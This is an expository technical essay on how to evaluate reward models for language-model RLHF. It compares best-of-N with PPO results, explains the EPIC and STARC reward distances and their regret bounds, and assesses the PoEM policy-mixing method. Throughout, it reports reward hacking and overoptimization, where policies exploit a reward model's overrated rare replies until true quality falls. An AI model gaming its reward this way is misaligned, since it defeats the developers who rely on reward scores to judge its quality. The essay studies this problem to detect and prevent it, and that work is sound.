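There is a theoretical case for substituting best-of-N for training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-N is, in the limit, equivalent to reinforcement learning with a cap on the KL divergence. Frick and colleagues argue that choosing from 32 replies moves a policy's output about as far as PPO typically does. But a real training run may move the output much further, or never reach the ideal solution that the proofs describe.

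Best-of-N can also miss rare errors that PPO would amplify. If a reward model greatly overrates a reply that the policy gives once in 10,000 attempts, a best-of-N test with 8,000 replies would include it about once, and the average score would hardly change.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that three ways of training a reward model gave similar best-of-N results, with a larger reward model as the ground truth. In PPO, however, two of the three soon led to reward hacking, and the policy's true quality fell.

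The 14 normally trained reward models in *RewardBench 2* show what this can mean for fixed tests. These are the correlations between four test scores and the two kinds of result, calculated from the paper's figures:

| Test | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.85 | −0.72 |

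Every test predicted the best-of-16 results to some extent, but none predicted the PPO results. The negative numbers come mostly from the reward models built on Llama, which scored well on the tests but were a poor match for the Tülu policy. A test that never involves the policy can't detect such a mismatch, and best-of-N didn't detect it either. With only 14 reward models, the differences between the tests are uncertain, but PPE's human votes predicted the best-of-16 results at least as well as RewardBench 2 did.

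*Personalized RewardBench* ran both kinds of check on the same small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and got a different result. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user with known preferences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that met the user's preferences and one that deliberately ignored them, and human reviewers found both generally accurate and helpful. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the quality of the replies as judged by a language model that knew the user's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1:

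| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Here the best-of-16 and PPO rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But best-of-16 results did not predict the harm that PPO could do. Best-of-16 improved on the starting policy with all six reward models, while PPO with two of them made the policy clearly worse. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which probably increased the damage.

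Accuracy on *Personalized RewardBench* correlates only modestly with these results, though the paper presents it as a faithful predictor of them. The rank correlation is 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO, compared with 0.14 or below for two older sets of personal preferences. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Most of the disagreement comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy but produced the second-best policy. Without it, the rank correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90. A developer could reasonably have rejected it for its low accuracy, which would have been a mistake with this policy. The same reward model ranked first for one of Shang and colleagues' four policies and last for the other three.

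### Validating a test with the method it replaces

Developers want these tests because training is too expensive, but the usual evidence that a test works is that it agrees with training results. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists correlation with the trained policy's performance among the qualities of a good reward model benchmark. This makes the argument for the tests circular. If training results are too expensive to collect, there will be too few to validate a test, and if they are unreliable, the test will have the same faults, such as a judge's bias toward numbered lists.

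Best-of-N sampling makes validation practical by reducing the compute it needs, but its results need to be checked against those from training. They agreed with PPO results in *Personalized RewardBench* and disagreed in *RewardBench 2*, so neither finding can be assumed to hold in general.

The circularity is less serious if a team can validate a test once and use it many times. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with a different reward model, and finds a test that predicts the results well. It can then screen 300 new reward models with the test and train policies with only the three that score best. That takes 23 training runs instead of 300. The test doesn't have to be perfect, because the team can still catch a bad choice in the last three runs.

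A substitute test works as long as the new reward models and training runs resemble the ones used to validate it. A test that worked for ordinary reward models may fail for generative ones. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, for example, two generative reward models with almost equal accuracy produced very different policies. A new starting policy, algorithm or KL penalty can also change which reward model is best. The test saves nothing if a team has to repeat the 20 validation runs after every such change.

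A successful test can also become less reliable because developers start to optimize for it. Xu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that an automatic text score's correlation with human ratings is no longer enough once people use the score as a target, since they may find ways to raise it without improving the text. A reward model test carries the same risk when developers choose their data and settings by its leaderboard. Its earlier correlation with training results may no longer hold, because it was measured on reward models that nobody had tuned to the test.

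New test items help against memorization but not against changes in the training setup. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect fresh votes from Chatbot Arena at any time. To check whether the test still works after the setup changes, a team could keep a few reward models from the original validation, with high, middling and low test scores, and train new policies with them. If the policies no longer rank in the expected order, the team should stop relying on the test until it has done a larger validation.

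## Can the result of training be predicted from the rewards?

Checking a low-compute test against training results assumes that those results accurately measure the reward model's quality. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) questioned that assumption in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They studied reward functions for simulated robots, where the usual check is to train a policy and watch what it does. If the policy does badly, its behaviour doesn't show whether the reward function is wrong or the training algorithm failed to optimize a good one.

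A policy can also perform well when the learned reward function is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks C above B. The policy still goes to A, so testing it doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing a learned reward function directly with a trusted one, without training a policy.

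### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Two reward functions can look very different and still favor the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does "shaping", which gives each state a value Φ and adds this amount to the reward for every move:

γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Over a long run, the added amounts cancel except for the value of the starting state, which the policy can't change.

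Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, and γ is 0.5. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for every move that ends in the kitchen. Another multiplies those rewards by ten and adds shaping, where Φ is 20 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall.

| Move | First function | Second function | First, corrected | Second, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 5 |
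| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −20 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

Under the second function, the best policy is still to go to the kitchen and stay there, because the robot gets a reward of 20 for entering the kitchen, −20 for leaving it, and 0 for staying in either room.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes the shaping. In this example, the corrected reward for a move is

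reward for the move + γ · (average reward for moves from the next state) − (average reward for moves from the current state) − γ · (average reward for all moves)

Under the second function, the average reward is 10 for moves from the hall, −10 for moves from the kitchen, and 0 across all moves. The corrected reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 20 + 0.5 × (−10) − 10 − 0 = 5.

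The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of corrected rewards, over a chosen collection of moves. The distance is then

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

In the table, the corrected rewards differ only by a factor of ten, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. Without the correction, ρ would be 0.71 and the distance 0.38. Unrelated reward functions have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1.

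Gleave and colleagues tested the measure in a maze where a simulated point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They calculated the distance from the true reward using random moves, an expert's moves and a mixture of the two. The table gives the distances for random and mixed moves. The last column shows how the trained policies did by the true reward, where values closer to zero are better:

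| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixed moves | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
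| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The four learned reward functions support the method, since policies trained on the two with small distances from the true reward performed well. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward function, Mirage, to mislead the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so the measured distance was tiny, but the policy trained on Mirage performed very poorly. Overoptimization in chat models can happen the same way if the reward model scores a rare kind of reply too highly.

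A later study, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), found no such link. It used language models to write reward functions for simulated robots and measured each function's EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward. The correlation between this distance and the trained policies' benchmark ranks was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another. Most of the written functions were much closer to the benchmark's reward than random functions were, which may have hidden a link. Another likely reason for the weak correlations is that EPIC distance ignores how easy a reward function is to learn from. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it can greatly change how soon training finds it, much as reward variance does for chat models.

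### What a regret bound promises

Regret is the true reward lost by using one policy instead of a better one, usually the best. Gleave and colleagues proved that if a policy is optimal for the learned reward function, then

regret ≤ 16 · K · (size of the true rewards) · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K reflects how well the collection of moves covers the moves that the optimal policies make. If an optimal policy makes some move ten times as often as that move appears in the collection, K is at least 10.

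This guarantee is loose. A distance of 0.01 means a correlation of 0.9998, but with K at 10, rewards of size 1 and γ at 0.99, the bound still allows a regret of up to 160. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200 even without the bound.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects that this bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards, which shaping can make huge even if all policies earn almost the same. Its STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) instead relate the loss to the gap between what the best and worst policies earn. The metrics are also unaffected by how a reward function divides an action's reward among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same.

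Suppose the learned reward function rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true reward lost by switching from 1 to 2 is at most

U · (best policy's true reward − worst policy's) · (STARC distance)

They also prove that for some such pair of policies the loss is at least

L · (best policy's true reward − worst policy's) · (STARC distance)

U and L are positive constants that don't depend on the two reward functions. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some switch would cause a large loss. The EPIC distance has no such lower bound, because it can be positive for two reward functions that rank all policies identically.

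Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the matching STARC metric. Distances were harder to estimate for a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. Two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is zero, had an estimated distance of 0.90, compared with 1.71 for a reward function and its opposite. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order, but a team could not use a cutoff near zero to decide which ones were safe.

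### Low average error can still mean high regret

With chat models, there is usually no trusted reward function to compare the reward model with, only people's choices between replies. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that collecting more of these choices can reduce the reward model's average error without making the policy good. In their simplified setting, the average error on the kinds of replies that people compared shrinks as the data grow. But for any number of comparisons, there are cases where a policy that always picks the highest-scoring reply has an expected regret of at least 0.1. The score of a rarely compared reply is mostly a guess, and the policy picks that reply whenever the guess is too high.

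Zhu, Jordan and Jiao address this by lowering the scores of replies that the data cover poorly. The regret then shrinks as the data grow, provided the comparisons cover the good replies well enough.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a formula for how the policy's movement magnifies error. For scores between 0 and 1,

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C · √(average squared error on the training data)

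C is 1 if the policy's replies have the same distribution as the reward model's training data, and grows as the two distributions move apart. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of the training replies perfectly and overrates the other 1% by 0.5. The square root of its average squared error is 0.05. If the policy learns to give overrated replies half the time, C is about 5, and the formula allows an error of 0.25. The actual error is also 0.25, because half of the policy's replies are scored 0.5 too high.

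A KL penalty limits this movement but may not prevent the problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if extreme errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured did not seem to have such errors, but future ones could.

### Why the guarantees are hard to apply to chat models

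The biggest obstacle is that the true reward is unavailable. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distance metrics for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward model trained on a large amount of human data as a stand-in. Another reward model's distance to the true reward is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the true reward, but nobody can measure that last distance either.

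Coverage is also impossible to achieve. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens, and no dataset can include all the kinds that matter. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes a weaker assumption, under which the data only have to cover policies within a set KL divergence of the starting model. Even this assumption is hard to meet, because a policy can raise a reply's probability from one in a million to one in ten with a divergence of only about 1.06, which is less than the divergence from choosing the best of eight replies.

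The distances also ignore the scale of the scores, even though doubling them has the same effect on training as halving β.

### Combining policies that already exist

PoEM (Product of Experts Mixing), a method from Hamidieh and colleagues, instead predicts the policy that a new reward model would produce. It imitates that policy by mixing several others already trained from the same starting model, each with a different reward model.

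The method relies on the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability × exp(score / β). If the new reward model's score is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the formula implies

log π_new = log π_start + w₁ · (log π₁ − log π_start) + w₂ · (log π₂ − log π_start) + … + constant

Suppose the new score is half of one old score plus half of another. If one old policy made a reply 4 times as likely as it was before training and the other made it 9 times as likely, the new policy should make it √4 × √9 = 6 times as likely, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. In practice, PoEM applies the formula to each token in turn, which only approximates applying it to whole replies.

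To find the weights, the team collects several replies to each of a few hundred prompts and scores them with the new reward model. For each reply, they also calculate how much more likely it is under each old policy than under the starting model. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of numbers, they choose the weights that best reproduce the new scores. In tests with simple programmed rewards, about 100 prompts with four replies each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323.

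A new reward model is rarely an exact weighted sum of old ones, but policies seem to differ from each other in fewer ways than the rewards that trained them. Hamidieh and colleagues trained ten policies with varied public reward models, then tried to reconstruct each reward model and each policy from the other nine. The other reward models typically explained 50% of the variation in a reward model's scores, while the other policies explained 88% of the variation in how a policy had changed during training. A mixture of existing policies can therefore approximate the policy a new reward model would train, even when no mixture of existing reward models approximates the new reward model.

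### The test on an 8B reward model

In the most impressive result, Hamidieh and colleagues predicted the outcome of training a policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They based the prediction on five policies trained with smaller reward models from the same family (0.6 to 4 billion parameters), and trained a sixth with the 8B model to check it. All six policies started from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, and were trained with PPO.

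PoEM's mixture matched the reward gain of the policy trained with the 8B model. On 325 of 347 test prompts, the mixture's next-token predictions were also closer to that policy's than those of a second policy trained with the 8B model. The fitted mixture gave weight to only two of the five policies, mostly to the one trained with the 3B reward model.

A second training run is an easier baseline to beat than it sounds, because each run contains its own random variation, while a mixture averages some of it out. If that variation is independent and equally large in both runs, a prediction with no random variation would have, on average, half the second run's squared distance to the first run.

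The test was also easy. The smaller reward models were trained on the same preference data as the 8B model, and the best of them alone explained 84% of the variation in its scores. Hamidieh and colleagues tested only one large reward model this way.

With nine policies trained on reward models from other developers, PoEM recovered 60% of the reward gain. Using the 8B reward model to choose the best of 16 replies from the starting model recovered 70%. The mixture's KL divergence from the real policy was 83% of the starting model's, so it was only slightly closer. Combining all 14 policies recovered 88%, less than the best single policy among them, so adding unrelated policies made the prediction worse.

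Results were similar when Hamidieh and colleagues predicted each of the ten varied policies from the other nine. The mixtures recovered a median of 56% of the gain, compared with 60% for best-of-16. In a comparison of reward models, the predicted policies could easily rank in the wrong order if PoEM recovers all of one model's gain and 60% of another's.

A "coverage" score gives some warning that a prediction will fail. It is the share of the variation in the new reward model's scores that the fitted weights explain on replies left out of the fit. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and was no closer to the real policy than the starting model was. Across three sets of policies, 3 of 23 predictions with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage. But the cutoff for high coverage had to differ between sets.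 In a fourth set, all four predictions had coverage near zero and still recovered 56 to 83% of the gain.

### What a prediction costs and what it can replace

PoEM can save training, but a team must first train the initial policies. Based on the paper's settings, a PPO run in the 8B test needed scores for about 59,000 replies, while fitting the weights needed about 6,000. The five initial policies took five PPO runs, so if all runs cost the same, PoEM saves money only from the sixth new reward model onward. Generating text also requires running the starting model alongside every policy in the mixture.

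A new starting model needs a new set of policies. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test larger chat models, or whether a set trained on one collection of prompts can predict training on another. The method is therefore most promising for a team that has one small policy and tries many variants of a reward model, such as versions trained on slightly different preference data.

If the team already trusts one reward model and wants a copy that is cheaper to run, a distance metric could save some of those runs. A large distance measured on varied replies would be a good reason to drop a candidate. A small distance would justify a training run but not replace it, because the copy might still train the policy too slowly or overrate replies missing from the comparison.

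Neither method shows whether people would like the result. Recovering all of the 8B model's gain means that the 8B model itself scored the mixture as highly as the real policy. If that reward model overrates long replies, an accurate prediction will also contain long replies. Unlike a distance, PoEM produces text that people or an LLM judge can read before the team pays for training.

Even someone who reads the predicted replies carefully can miss a flaw that only real training would exploit. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the coverage score won't change if a rare reply with a badly wrong score is missing from the sample used to fit the weights. PPO can find such a reply and make it common, so someone still has to judge the trained policy's replies.
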